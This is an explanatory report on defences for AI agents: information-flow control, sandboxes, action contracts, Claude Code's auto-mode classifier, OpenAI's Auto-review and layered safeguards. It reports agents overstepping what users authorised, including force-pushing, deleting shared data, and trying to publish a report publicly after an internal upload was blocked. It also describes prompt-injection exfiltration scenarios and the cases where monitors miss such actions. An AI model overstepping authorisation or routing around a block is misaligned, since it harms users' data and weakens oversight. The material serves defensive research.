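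One solution uses two models. A planner reads the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but never reads emails, web pages or other untrusted text. The harness stores each of these in a variable, and the planner refers to it by name. A second model, which has no tools, can read the variable and pull out a detail such as an order number. In CaMeL, a 2025 system of this kind, the planner writes the whole plan as a short program before the agent reads any untrusted text. An instruction hidden in a complaint might then change the order number that the second model reports, but it couldn't add a step that emails the customer list to a stranger.

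According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. It completed none of the open-ended tasks in *AgentDyn* with any of the four main models tested. CaMeL writes its plan in advance, so the plan can't include a login page that the planner doesn't know about.

Other systems let the agent read untrusted text but track what it has read, a technique called information-flow control. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced one such system, FIDES. Every piece of data has two labels, one for whether its source is trusted and one for who may read it. When the agent combines several pieces, the result takes the strictest labels:

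- Trust: the result is trusted only if every input is trusted.
- Readers: the result's readers are those who may read every input. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read an order, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a complaint, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Code checks the labels before each consequential tool call. The agent may act only if its decision is based entirely on trusted data, and may send data only to people on that data's list of readers. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in its benchmark tests. The guarantee depends on accurate labels, though, and these systems usually treat the user's message as trusted, so text that a user copies in from a malicious website counts as trusted too.

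This rule is awkward for a support assistant because refunds depend on customers' complaints, which are untrusted, so a person would have to approve each refund. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) reduces the number of approvals by letting the agent ask a person to endorse a piece of text, which relabels it as trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, the person can endorse it once instead of approving ten separate actions. The paper's agent, Prudentia, also takes the policies into account when planning, and on AgentDojo it needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions than earlier designs. The risk of endorsement is that the person may overlook a hidden instruction in the email and endorse that too.

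### Shell commands and browser clicks

Coding agents usually have a tool that runs shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. The tool's argument is itself a program that can load scripts and start other programs, so nobody can reliably predict its effects from its text. An ordinary sandbox helps only partly, because its list of permitted addresses never changes. Fetching a public web page is normally harmless, but it leaks confidential data if the agent has put that data into the address.

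Flowsh, which Kim and colleagues developed largely at Microsoft, checks the effects of a command instead of its text. It runs the command in a sandbox, records which files it opens and which servers it contacts, and combines their labels as FIDES does. Flowsh holds file changes in a temporary layer and applies them to the real files only if the policy allows them or the user approves. It must check network requests before they are sent, because data can't be taken back once a server has received it.

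Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with three ordinary sandboxes on 17 office tasks, using GPT-6.2 Sol. On each system, they ran every task three times with an approver available and three times without one.

| System | Tasks completed, with approver | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed, no approver | Attacks that succeeded, no approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 100% |
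| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0% |

The attack column shows the worst case, in which the attacker dictates everything the model writes once it has read the malicious text. A real model would resist some of the attacks, so fewer than 100% would succeed against the lax sandbox. The approver was also idealized and never made a mistake.

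When nobody could approve exceptions, Flowsh completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data but just 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. It therefore mainly hinders work like customer support, where most of the input comes from strangers. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Flowsh needed 0.4 approvals per completed task, compared with 9.7 for the lax sandbox, but it completed 67.8% of the tasks rather than 77.5%. Some tasks failed because Flowsh shuts down every program that a command has started, including servers the tasks still needed.

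Clicks in a web browser are hard to control because a click is only a position on the screen, and the same position might hold "View order" on one page and "Refund order" on the next. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that instead applies its rules to the messages the browser sends to the website. Issuing a refund sends a refund request, wherever on the screen the agent clicked. The rules depend on information from the website's developers about what each message does, so the method works best on sites whose developers provide it.

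### Contracts for business software

Business software already has code that checks who may do what, and an agent's actions can go through the same checks. Sohail and Haider build on this with typed action contracts. For each action, the company's developers specify its inputs, who may perform it, how to validate a request and which of the company's own functions carries it out.

The model receives only the actions that the current user may perform. When it proposes one, the software checks the permission again, looks for missing fields and applies the same validation rules it uses for staff. If the action is sensitive, the software then asks the user to confirm it. The company's own function makes the change, so a thirty-day limit in the refund function would apply to both the assistant and human staff.

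Contracts can also catch a change to the wrong record, which permission checks let through. If the assistant tries to update the record of "Maria Santos" and two customers have that name, the software changes nothing and returns both records so the assistant can ask which one is meant. In the trials by Sohail and Haider, the full system completed 23 of 25 tasks with no unsafe actions. With the safety layers off, the assistant completed 17. Specific error messages, such as one naming a missing field, helped the model correct its request. Without them, it tended to retry blindly or report a success that hadn't happened. This was a small test of one application by the people who designed the system, but it shows that restrictions don't always make an agent less capable.

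### Safe permissions that add up to harm

Least privilege limits each agent's permissions separately. Suppose the kitchen company has a support agent that can write notes on orders but can't pay refunds, and a finance agent that pays a refund when the notes confirm the damage. Each agent's permissions seem reasonable, but a customer who persuades the support agent to write "damage confirmed" gets a refund from the finance agent.

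Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such combinations before anyone deploys the agents. It starts by measuring how far apart two resources are in the company's structure:

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, where the whole company has depth 0 and a department has depth 1. F ranges from 1 to 2 and is higher for sensitive resources. Two resources in different departments are at least 0.5 apart, and two in the same department are at most 0.25 apart.

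The analysis then draws an arrow from one agent to another if two conditions hold. The first agent must be able to write something that the second reads, or the two must be able to communicate directly. The greatest distance between the resources involved must also reach a threshold that the company sets. For a link through shared data, those resources are the ones the first agent can write and the ones the second can read. With a threshold of 0.5, the support agent gets an arrow to the finance agent, because it writes order notes in one department and the finance agent reads payment records in another. Parisel counts the actions of every agent reachable by following the arrows as part of the first agent's "effective autonomy", so the support agent's effective autonomy now includes paying refunds.

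An arrow means only that one agent might influence another, and the theory has not been tested on real companies. Parisel offers the theory as an addition to least privilege. The kitchen company could have the finance agent check for a photo of the damage, or have a staff member decide on refunds when the only evidence is notes.

A single permitted call can also be wrong. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as a hotel listing written to make an agent choose that hotel over an equally valid one, and they left two such attacks out of their AgentDojo tests. If Maria falsely claims that her kettle arrived broken, every rule in her policy allows the assistant's refund, because it is under $200 and goes to the right customer for the right order. The company needs a person or another model to judge whether the refund is justified.

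## Classifiers that approve or block an agent's actions

A staff member at the kitchen company could decide the few refunds that depend on a customer's word, but coding agents require many more decisions. An agent fixing a single bug may run dozens of commands, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user to approve most of those that could change anything. Since March 2026, Claude Code has also offered auto mode, in which an action classifier makes these decisions instead. The classifier is a model that reads a proposed tool call and decides whether it may run.

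### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading permission prompts when there are too many of them. The 93% approval rate mentioned earlier comes from Anthropic's account of March 2026. By August the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably fine, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval.

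Many users avoid the prompts, so without a classifier their agents' actions often go unchecked. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes similar habits at OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". Such a rule permits nearly anything, since a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger.

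### Which actions the classifier reviews

Suppose a programmer at the kitchen company asks Claude Code to fix a refund page that shows the wrong date. Auto mode sorts the agent's actions into three tiers:

1. Safe tools and the user's own rules come first. Reading a file or searching for text can't change anything, so these actions run at once. So does any command that the programmer has specifically allowed, such as the one that runs the project's tests.
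2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review. The programmer can inspect and undo them with version control, which stores earlier versions of the code.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

Most actions never reach the third tier, so routine work stays fast. But a user's broad rules could let dangerous commands skip it too, so auto mode suspends rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one allowing any Python command. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such rules will always be incomplete.

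Later versions have added exceptions. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the classifier also reviews edits to certain protected files inside the project, and Claude Code asks the user the first time the agent tries to read a file outside the project.

### How it reaches a decision

The classifier is a general-purpose model with a policy prompt. The model was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and is now usually Claude Sonnet 5. It runs both stages of a two-stage cascade. An action that passes the quick yes-or-no check described earlier runs immediately. If the action fails, the model receives the same text with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before deciding. Because only that instruction changes, the second stage can reuse nearly all of the first stage's computation.

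Part of the classifier's prompt is the same for everyone. It explains how to work out what a command would really do, so that an agent can't hide a deletion inside a script with a harmless-sounding name. It also explains how to tell what the user has authorised. Anything the agent chose to do on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it.

Customers can edit the rest in plain language. The kitchen company would start with a list of its own servers and storage, because by default the classifier trusts only the current project and the online copies linked to it. Without that list, an upload to the company's own storage could look like a leak. The company can also change the rules on what to block. As Anthropic now describes them, these rules have an order of precedence:

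- A hard rule blocks an action whatever the user has asked for. The built-in hard rule forbids sending private data to outsiders.
- A soft rule blocks an action unless an exception covers it or the user has asked for exactly that action. Most of the built-in rules are soft, including those on putting software into live use and destroying cloud resources.

Even a hard rule in the prompt depends on how a model interprets it. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a rule in code, which takes effect before the classifier runs.

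### What the classifier reads

The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. The system removes the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls from the classifier's input.

Removing the agent's explanations from the classifier's input keeps the agent from persuading it to make a bad decision. An agent trying to delete a shared folder might write that the user had implicitly agreed, or that the folder was definitely its own. Removing tool results protects the classifier from prompt injection. If an instruction hidden in a web page leads the agent to upload the company's passwords, the classifier sees the proposed upload, which the user didn't ask for, but not the page.

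Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs and found that the classifier was worse at catching overeager actions when it saw the agent's explanations and results, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and contains more of the agent's framing. The classifier missed the fewest overeager actions when it saw only the tool calls, but without the user's messages, it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

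The drawback of withholding tool results is that the classifier can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent proposes to cancel job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't distinguish an ID the agent looked up from one it made up. Similarly, if the agent checks that a repository is private before uploading confidential code, the classifier doesn't receive the result of that check.

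Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps with facts that Claude Code collects itself. When a command could discard unsaved work, Claude Code first checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether an upload's destination is public or private.

This design is poorly suited to disputed refunds. In Claude Code, the person giving instructions usually has authority over the code, but in the support chat that person is Maria Santos, who wants the money. Her claim that the kettle arrived broken doesn't authorise a refund. A photo or delivery record might settle the dispute, but the agent would receive it as a tool result. A refund classifier would have to read that evidence, which would make it more exposed to instructions hidden there.

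### Scanning results and checking other agents

The main agent has to read tool results, so an instruction hidden in them can still mislead it. A separate scan checks files, web pages and other results first. When something looks like an injection, the scan passes the text on to the agent with a warning to treat it with suspicion and return to the user's request. To succeed, an attack therefore has to mislead the agent despite the scan and then produce an action that the classifier, which doesn't read the attack, accepts.

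An agent can also hand part of its work to a second agent. The second agent receives its task as if a user had written it, so everything in the task looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the handover, while it can still compare the task with the real user's request. When the second agent finishes, the classifier checks its work in case something it read has misled it. If the classifier finds a problem, it adds a warning to the second agent's report and still lets the first agent read the report.

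### The March results

Anthropic tested the classifier on the ordinary and overeager actions described earlier, and on artificial attempts to send private data outside the company. Its staff had either refused the overeager actions or identified them as dangerous afterwards.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 cases) | Real overeager actions missed (52 cases) | Artificial data leaks missed (1,000 cases) |
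|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Out of 10,000 ordinary actions, the first stage would wrongly block about 850, and the second stage would release all but 40 of them. But the second stage can't reduce the number of misses, and it adds to them whenever it releases an action that the first stage was right to block.

The 17% is based on only 52 overeager actions, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because it includes only problems that somebody noticed. Staff may have overlooked subtler actions, and the classifier might miss those more often.

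Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for someone who would otherwise turn off every check, but arguably a step back for someone who reads each command carefully. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, still recommended using it in isolated environments.

### Mistaking partial consent for consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a pull request (a set of code changes submitted for review). The agent then proposed a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history and can erase other people's work. The user hadn't mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as permission for the next action.

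This kind of error is hard to fix because people rarely spell out every step they are willing to allow. A classifier that required explicit permission for everything would bring back the constant prompts. In March, Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Under the current, stricter rules, a user can clear a block only by naming both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. In Anthropic's example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. An approval normally covers one action. The August article gives no new miss rate for the 52 original actions, so it isn't clear how much the stricter wording has helped.

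Users can also forbid actions in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban. However, the classifier finds the ban by rereading the conversation each time, so the ban can be lost when Claude Code condenses older messages to save space in a long session. A rule in the settings file can't be lost this way.

Anthropic hired the safety company Apollo Research to look for failures of this and other kinds. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists the meaning of user authorisation among the main problems for developers of such monitors, especially when a task runs for hours or days. Another problem is whether a monitor should step in when an agent writes a risky change or wait until the agent runs or publishes it. Waiting avoids blocking some work that would never have caused harm, but it leaves fewer chances to catch the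 problem.

Apollo inserted artificial failures into records of real coding sessions and sent Anthropic the ones that got past the classifier. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the shared cases and a separate set that Anthropic never received. The improvement carried over to the separate set, where the new version caught about half of the failures the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

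### After a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent's tool call returns the refusal, along with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to look for a way around the block. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the publication and asked the user what to do next.

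At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 reviewed actions has about a 55% chance of at least one false block. The agent can continue after a false block, usually with only one extra attempt.

Further attempts also give a harmful action more chances to get through. If an agent kept proposing variants of the same harmful action, and each had an independent 17% chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing would be 43% after three attempts and 84% after ten. Real attempts are probably less independent, since a classifier that blocks one variant may well block the next, but a limit is still useful. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user to approve actions again.

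That works only if a user is present. In March, Claude Code ended an unattended session when it reached either limit. According to the current documentation, the action stays blocked but the agent keeps working. Long unattended jobs are therefore less likely to stop halfway, but a misled agent can make more attempts. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

### The comparison with human reviewers

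For the August study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved, and allowed only 6 that they refused. Both missed 110. Adding a tired reviewer after the classifier would therefore have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

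Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but, as fatigue set in, only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's refusal rate didn't change with session length.

The study is good evidence that people stop reading routine prompts, but it probably exaggerates the gap between the classifier and an attentive owner. The testers had no code of their own at stake, and someone guarding a company's live database would have more reason to read each command. The planted commands were obviously dangerous, so they didn't test the classifier on cases where the user's consent was ambiguous, which caused most of its misses in March. The study also didn't compare how often people and the classifier block harmless commands.

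Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Such harm was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

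After these results, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August. In late October, it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps. According to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode is the starting mode in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan, from version 2.1.283 of Claude Code. Claude Code had reached version 2.1.322 by 12 November, when Soldani (2026) checked it for *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*.

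The default rules have also loosened in at least one respect. In March, they blocked the agent from pushing changes directly to a project's main branch. They now allow this for the repository the agent is working in, although the classifier still checks what the push contains. A company that wants a person to approve every push has to add a rule.

### The commissioned prompt-injection test

Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection against Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The test used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, each run ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm to a real user, such as fraud or the theft of private data.

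| Models | Attacks that succeeded without automatic review | Attacks that succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, 137 of 720 attack attempts succeeded without review and 42 succeeded with it, so the reviewer stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would have worked.

The Claude figures are much weaker evidence about auto mode. The 0.09% success rate is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, 720 on each of three models. Even if auto mode had no effect, both successes would fall in the unprotected runs about one time in four. The models resisted nearly every attempt, so the result is mainly evidence about how Anthropic trained them.

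Repeated runs of one scenario also tend to give similar results, so ten runs provide less evidence than ten different attacks. If the results are treated as 72 separate tests, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4% on similar scenarios.

Anthropic paid for and published the test, in which it did better than OpenAI. It discloses several limits. Trajectory Labs used its own connection to the web browser, so the test left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions. The test used the versions available on 17 July, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results. The attacks were tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody revised them for the models in the test. The attacks were therefore new to every model tested, but they may understate what an adaptive attacker could do, as the fixed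 attacks on Progent may.

The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but wants more independent confirmation that it stops prompt injection. He points out that 11% of the dangerous commands in the August study still got through. In response, he is looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

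### Harm that the command doesn't reveal

Two independent tests produced much higher miss rates than Anthropic's. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that auto mode missed 81.0% of unauthorised actions when requests were deliberately written to leave the limits of the task unclear, partly because many of the actions were file edits that skip the classifier. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier, on tasks whose harm was hidden in code that a command would start. Of these tasks, 62.7% ended in harm, compared with 71.6% with no approval step.

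For example, programmers often type `make clean && make` to delete temporary files and rebuild a program. A separate file in the project determines what the command deletes, which may be only temporary files or the source code as well. A classifier that reads only the command cannot distinguish between these cases.

Wu and colleagues propose a system called Caper that runs each command before deciding on it. It works in four steps:

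1. Caper saves a copy of the agent's closed working environment.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off and records which files change, which passwords or keys the command reads and which connections it attempts.
3. A model reads a short report of these effects, together with the user's request and the conversation so far, and decides whether they fit the task.
4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

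Flowsh, from the previous section, also runs commands before approving them, but it applies fixed rules to labelled data where Caper asks a model.

To test Caper, the researchers built 102 dangerous tasks and paired each with a harmless task that had the same request and command. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly blocked 1.0% of the harmless ones. Without the report of effects, the same model wrongly blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. When the model was asked to predict the effects instead, it prevented about as much harm as when the effects were observed, but it still wrongly blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks because predictions left it uncertain.

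Inside Claude Code, replacing the built-in classifier with Caper cut the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm from 62.7% to 6.9%, with the same agent and approving model. On a broader benchmark, where less of the harm was hidden, that share fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. These tasks used a weaker agent, GLM-5.3-Flash, and a different classifier from the one Anthropic uses, so they test the design of auto mode more than the product.

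Caper has to switch off the network during its trial run of a command, but many ordinary tasks need the network, so a company would have to arrange safe exceptions. A malicious program could also do nothing harmful during the trial run and attack later. Wu and colleagues didn't test attackers who try this.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex uses a sandbox as its first line of defence. The agent can work freely inside it, but needs approval to do anything beyond it, such as contacting a website. OpenAI's Auto-review, released in April 2026, sends these requests to a second agent instead of a person. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use:

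- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
- 713 went to the reviewer and received approval.
- 7 went to the reviewer and were denied. In four of these cases, the agent found a safer way to continue, and in three it stopped to ask the user.

Under manual approval, a person would have faced 720 interruptions. The reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection in three serious categories. Including injections that led to deleted or altered data lowered the second figure to 90.2%, though the researchers considered most of the additional misses too minor to block. These cases were artificial, so the results aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17% miss rate on real actions. In its own red-teaming, OpenAI also misled the reviewer into approving some commands.

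OpenAI made nearly the opposite choice from Anthropic about what the reviewer should read. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not its private reasoning. It can also look up missing facts, as long as it changes nothing. It could therefore find out where a job number came from, but it might also read content from a malicious web page.

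It is not yet clear whether a classifier should receive the whole conversation or only the command. Anthropic's classifier did worse when given more text. In tests by Wu and colleagues, a model given the whole conversation let through 17.6% of harmful cases, compared with 44.1% when given only the command, but it wrongly blocked 61.8% of the matching harmless cases, up from 52.0%. Their tasks hid the harm in project files, where the conversation might reveal it, while Anthropic's tested whether the user had consented. The better choice may depend on whether a company worries more about allowing harmful actions or blocking harmless ones.

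Other coding tools have adopted similar classifiers. Qoder, for instance, lets developers guide its classifier with plain-language rules, such as one that allows edits to test files but discourages deletions elsewhere.

Auto-review never examines actions that stay inside the sandbox, so a sandbox that allows too much can let harmful actions through unreviewed. One that is too restrictive sends the reviewer many harmless requests. In that case, OpenAI advises companies to adjust the sandbox, for example by adding a folder the agent often needs, instead of teaching the reviewer to keep approving the same requests.

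## How the layers combine

Codex has two layers, a sandbox and a reviewer, and many systems have more. The layers cover the same danger so that one can catch what another misses, an approach engineers call defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of nuclear power, which needs emergency plans as well as reliable plants.

### Two requests, layer by layer

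The kitchen company could add five checks around its support assistant, in addition to the policy prompt that the model reads. Two customers then write in. Maria Santos says her kettle exploded the first time she used it, attaches a photo of the pieces and asks for a refund. The other customer says only that the details of a complaint are in the attached document, which contains a hidden instruction to send customer records to an outside address.

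| Layer | What it reads | Maria's kettle | The complaint document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The customer's message | "Exploded" raises the score, but not above the threshold | The message is harmless and passes |
| Scan of documents and tool results | Attachments and order records | Finds nothing suspicious | Might detect the instruction, but here it misses it |
| Main model with policy prompt | Everything so far | Applies the exception for damaged items and proposes a $62 refund | Should ignore the instruction, but here it follows it |
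| Rules in code | The tool call and its arguments | Right customer, under $200, within ninety days: allowed | Other customers' records and an unknown email address: blocked |
| Action classifier | The message, attachments and proposed call | The refund fits the request and the photo: approved | Would probably object to the email, unless the document misled it too |
| Output classifier | The reply | "Your refund is on its way" passes | "We're looking into your complaint" passes |

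Any of the five checks could have mistakenly blocked Maria's refund. In the complaint case, the input and output classifiers could not have helped, however accurate they were, because the message and the reply were both harmless. The rules in code stopped the theft just by comparing the records with the customer's account and the email address with the one on file, without detecting the hidden instruction.

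Customer-service agents do propose calls like these. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes code checks for agents that use tools, reports 572 calls without proper authorisation in its tests. Of these, 268 acted on something the customer didn't own.

### The arithmetic of two checks

If one layer misses 20% of harmful requests and another misses 10%, the share that gets past both depends on how much their errors overlap:

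P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

- With independent errors, the second layer misses 10% of what the first missed: 20% × 10% = 2%.
- If the second layer misses 40% of what the first missed: 20% × 40% = 8%.
- At worst, the first layer misses everything that the second one misses: 10%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the same quantity in terms of the correlation ρ between the two layers' errors, where p₁ and p₂ are their separate miss rates:

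P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For these two layers the square root is 0.12, so a correlation of 0.5 gives the 8% joint miss rate. Each layer's own miss rate is the same in all three cases, so a company can't work out the joint rate by testing each layer separately.

False blocks add up differently from misses, because one mistaken layer is enough to block a harmless request. If two layers each wrongly block 0.5% of harmless requests, together they block 0.5% when they always block the same ones and 1% when they never do. A company that picks very different layers, whose mistakes overlap less, will therefore catch more harmful requests but also block more harmless ones.

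A system could instead block a request only when both layers flag it. If the layers' errors were independent, false blocks would fall to 0.0025%, but misses would rise to 28%, because a harmful request would get through if either layer missed it. Auto mode combines its two stages this way.

### Which errors overlap

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap between checks on agents' actions. The test included 560 actions that a guardrail should block. Yang checked the text of each action against 174 fixed pattern-matching rules and had four language models judge the same actions.

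| Pair of checks | Miss rates alone | Joint rate if independent | Measured joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Each of the two judges missed about half of what the other had missed. Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln P / ln g

Here P is the measured joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. The rules and the judge together were equivalent to 2.06 layers, while the two judges were equivalent to 1.32. Judges from different companies also overlapped, with GPT-5.5 and a DeepSeek model equivalent to 1.38 layers.

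A layer's own miss rate was a poor guide to what it would add. When Yang added rules for cloud services to the rule set, its miss rate fell by at least a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

The default fixed rules missed 52.9% of 87 actions from areas they weren't written for, such as cloud services. The study also didn't include attacks adapted to the checks, so the 1.3% figure doesn't apply to an attacker who knows the rules.

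The judges probably fail together in part because some cases are hard for every model, though Yang couldn't determine how much of the overlap this explains. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a decades-old software experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Classifiers can also share a gap in their training. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Telugu, an Indian language, written in another alphabet. If the input classifier can't read it, the output classifier probably can't either.

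Adding more layers of the same kind doesn't remove such a gap. *SAGE* (2026) considers a common cause that can defeat every layer at once and affects a share γ of cases. If the layers' errors are otherwise independent, with miss rates ε₁, ε₂ and so on, the guarantee is:

P(all miss) ≤ γ + ε₁ × ε₂ × …

Each extra layer shrinks the product but leaves γ unchanged. If 1% of harmful messages are in a language that none of the company's classifiers can process, adding a tenth classifier with the same gap won't bring the guarantee below 1%. A limit on refund size would still work, because it doesn't depend on the language of the message.

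Layers therefore help most when they use different evidence. The kitchen company would gain more from a rule about email addresses than from a second classifier on the customer's message. Anthropic pairs a probe with a text classifier for the same reason, though the two methods' errors are only partly independent.

### Removing one layer at a time

Researchers can measure what a layer contributes by removing it and repeating the attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed built a stack of seven layers around Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model. The layers included a guard model that read prompts and answers, two probes, two filters for unusual text and a system prompt that encouraged refusals. An automated attacker that knew the defences tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests. The researchers also sent 100 harmless prompts on similar topics.

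| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No added layers | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| All seven layers | 2% | 83% |
| All except the guard model | 57% | 82% |

The guard model provided nearly all the protection. The difference between 3% and 2% is too small to distinguish from chance, but the other six layers more than tripled the number of harmless prompts that went unanswered.

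Testing each layer separately would have made the stack look better than it was. From those tests, the expected result was that 47% of attacks would get past the six layers without the guard model, and that the full stack would turn away 60% of harmless prompts. The full stack turned away 23 prompts that no single layer had stopped. Some layers change the prompt or the model's behaviour, so the next layer receives different input than it did when tested alone.

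The exact figures depend on the attacker and the model. A second automated attacker, with a much smaller budget, got past the guard model 19% of the time. Vicuna-7B refuses far less than current models, so training contributed little to its defence.

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested defences with and without an output filter that blocked replies repeating text from the system prompt. The study was led by Swept AI, a company that sells tools for checking AI systems. The researchers put three secrets in a system prompt and had an automated attacker try to extract them. With every defence in place, nothing leaked in 5,000 attempts. Without the output filter, 23 attempts extracted something, though never one of the secrets.

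The filter also prevented every leak when it was the only defence. But the test favoured it, because the scoring program checked for exact copies of the text, much as the filter did. Both would have missed a reworded leak. Deep and colleagues also advise keeping secrets out of prompts where possible, which would make this filter less important.

*MAS-Guard* (2026) provides evidence for scanning documents before the model reads them. It protects groups of agents with local checks on what each agent reads and does, and broader checks on whether their work fits their tasks and roles. On one benchmark, attacks succeeded 15.0% of the time with only the local checks and 36.6% with only the broader check by a language model. In one example from another benchmark, a retrieved document contained an instruction to solve an unrelated problem. The local check blocked the document. Without that check,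 the instruction reached the model and the attack succeeded.

### Paired checks in commercial systems

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber uses the same small language model to check both the messages its customer-facing agents receive and the replies they write. Developers list what each agent is for, and the guardrail blocks anything outside that list. For example, a ride-booking assistant should not give medical advice, even to someone with no bad intentions.

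On a benchmark of messages and replies, the classifier missed 25.0% of what it should have blocked when it had only a general description of the agent. With a refined list of permitted requests and replies, it missed 4.7%, and the false-block rate stayed at about 3.6%. Most of the improvement came from requests outside the agent's purpose, for which the detection rate rose from 57.3% to 93.5%. When Pal and colleagues also added a list of forbidden requests, misses fell to 2.0% but false blocks rose to 8.2%.

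Uber reports lower error rates in production, under 1% for false blocks and under 2% for misses. In a speed test, half of the checks took about 25 milliseconds or less and 90% took about 61 milliseconds or less, so customers would hardly notice the delay from two checks.

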